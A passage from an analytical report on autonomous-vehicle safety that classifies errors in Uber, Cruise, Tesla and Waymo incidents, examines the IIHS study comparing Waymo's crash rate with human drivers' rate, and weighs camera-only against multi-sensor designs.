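A third recall shows why it can be difficult to classify errors after the fact. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might drive at speed into motorway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error.

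### Model error, system error or both

In the table, a system error is any fault outside the perception model.

| Case | Model error | System error | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Unstable, wrong labels | Lost positions, delayed braking, disabled backup, distracted driver | How much better labels alone would have helped |
| Cruise, 2023 | Lost track of the woman, misjudged the collision | No slowing for a nearby crash, moved without human approval | What the software update changed |
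| Tesla, poor visibility | Missed or lost vehicles ahead | Late or missing warnings | How often this happens, and in which versions |
| Tesla, stationary cars | Unknown | Unknown | Why the cars stopped |
| Waymo, school buses | Possibly misread signals | Moved on too early | Why violations continued after the update |
| Waymo, flooded road | None established | Slowed but did not stop | Whether the car misjudged the depth |
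| Waymo, construction zones | Possibly failed to recognise zones | Possibly wrong priorities | The share of each |

System errors are probably involved in most of these cases, but that is weak evidence that improving the system is the better use of effort. A serious crash usually happens only after several layers have failed, so investigators who look for a fault outside the model will nearly always find one. They also know which danger to look for, whereas a designer has to guard against thousands. Investigations also leave out the many occasions when a more accurate model recognised a pedestrian and no crash occurred.

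### Waymo's crash rate

Fleet statistics avoid part of this problem because they include uneventful driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to count in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

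The human figures come from crashes reported to police in the same urban areas and years. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time, but they could not restrict the human figures to passenger cars or particular times of day. The comparison group includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so the result compares Waymo with people as they actually drive, rather than with a careful driver.

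| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 98% to 63% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 74% to 41% lower |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 85% lower | 94% to 60% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
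| With a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The evidence is weakest for pedestrians and cyclists, the people a perception model most needs to detect. At the human crash rate, Waymo would be expected to have about four crashes with pedestrians and two or three with cyclists. It had one and three, and these counts are too small to establish a difference. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but only about one would be expected at the human rate over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

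Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

#### How the researchers counted crashes

The hardest part of the study was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report even very minor contacts to the regulator, while human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They counted doubtful cases as crashes.

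That judgement strongly affects the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents on public roads, and the researchers excluded 308 of them as too minor, leaving 64. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so its advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 incidents. Across all companies in the study, the records of 16% of the excluded incidents mention police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's exclusions were added to its crashes, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

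Other problems are harder to quantify. Waymo supplied its own mileage, many incident descriptions contained redactions, and the researchers had no breakdown of mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drove more on slow streets, that could account for some of the difference. Waymo's 81% lower rate of injury crashes is also partly due to empty cars, since nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes.

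In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The limit on scale matters because the fleet has grown quickly and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, more than five times the distance in the study. The study ends before the recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones.

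#### Why the rate cannot be divided

The 68% figure is good evidence that Waymo's complete system crashes less often than human drivers in particular places, but it cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the perception model. Waymo's cars also have several kinds of sensor, planning software, remote staff and restrictions on where they drive, and the study does not compare Waymo cars that differ only in the model or only in the rest of the system. Comparing companies would not solve this, even if the others published their mileage, because their systems differ in all these respects at once.

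Waymo could learn more by comparing software versions that differ in only one part. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, detecting a halving of the crash rate would take about 37 million miles with each version, by the statistical standard used for the backup tests discussed earlier. Waymo's current fleet could drive that far. But at the study's rate of one pedestrian crash in 50 million miles, detecting a halving of the pedestrian crash rate would take more than two billion miles with each version.

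### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The closest thing to a natural comparison is between Tesla and Waymo. Tesla's cars used radar and cameras until the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar and radar. The companies disagree partly about whether to improve the model or give it more sensor data.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that additional sensors reduce safety because software may be unable to determine which one is right when they disagree. Waymo argues that cameras alone are not enough for a car without a human driver, because lidar and radar keep working in some conditions where cameras fail.

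The Uber crash gives Tesla's argument some support. The software lost the radar's estimate of the woman's speed when the lidar detected her as a different object, and interference between two sets of radars was one reason Uber disabled the factory brake. Conflict between sensors is a real drawback of adding them, but engineering can reduce it. Uber later addressed both problems by keeping an object's history when its label changed, moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide which braking command should have priority.

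The same crash also supports Waymo's argument. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before, slightly too late for the car to stop within Uber's braking limits. This is weak evidence about Tesla's present cameras, which are newer. The investigators also found that people at the scene could see much better than a separate dashboard camera's recording suggested. But neither Uber's nor Cruise's combination of sensors prevented a serious injury or death, so additional sensors help only if the software uses them well.

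Tesla's crashes in glare and fog suggest that relying on cameras has limits, but they don't establish how many of those crashes radar would have prevented. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant. The title suggests that radar improves safety, but it isn't test evidence. Tesla says that a newer way of processing the camera signal eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had this newer processing.

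Comparing the two companies' crash rates would not settle the matter either. Tesla sells cars to private owners, who drive them across the country on all kinds of road, while Waymo operates its own taxis in selected areas. A Tesla driver may prevent a crash that the software would have caused, or may fail to react because the software usually works. Waymo has no driver in the car, although remote staff can assist. Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage, whereas NHTSA has had to ask Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. It also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility.

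Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 offers a better comparison, because it involved one manufacturer, similar cars and a driver in every car. NHTSA has requested any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the change, and any comparisons between versions. Those results could still mislead if Tesla improved its camera software at the same time. A cleaner test would record camera and radar data from the same cars in fog, glare and dust, then run the same driving software on the recordings with and without the radar data. It could show how often radar detects a vehicle that the cameras miss and how often it adds a false alarm. Closed-loop tests would then have to establish how many of those differences lead to a crash.
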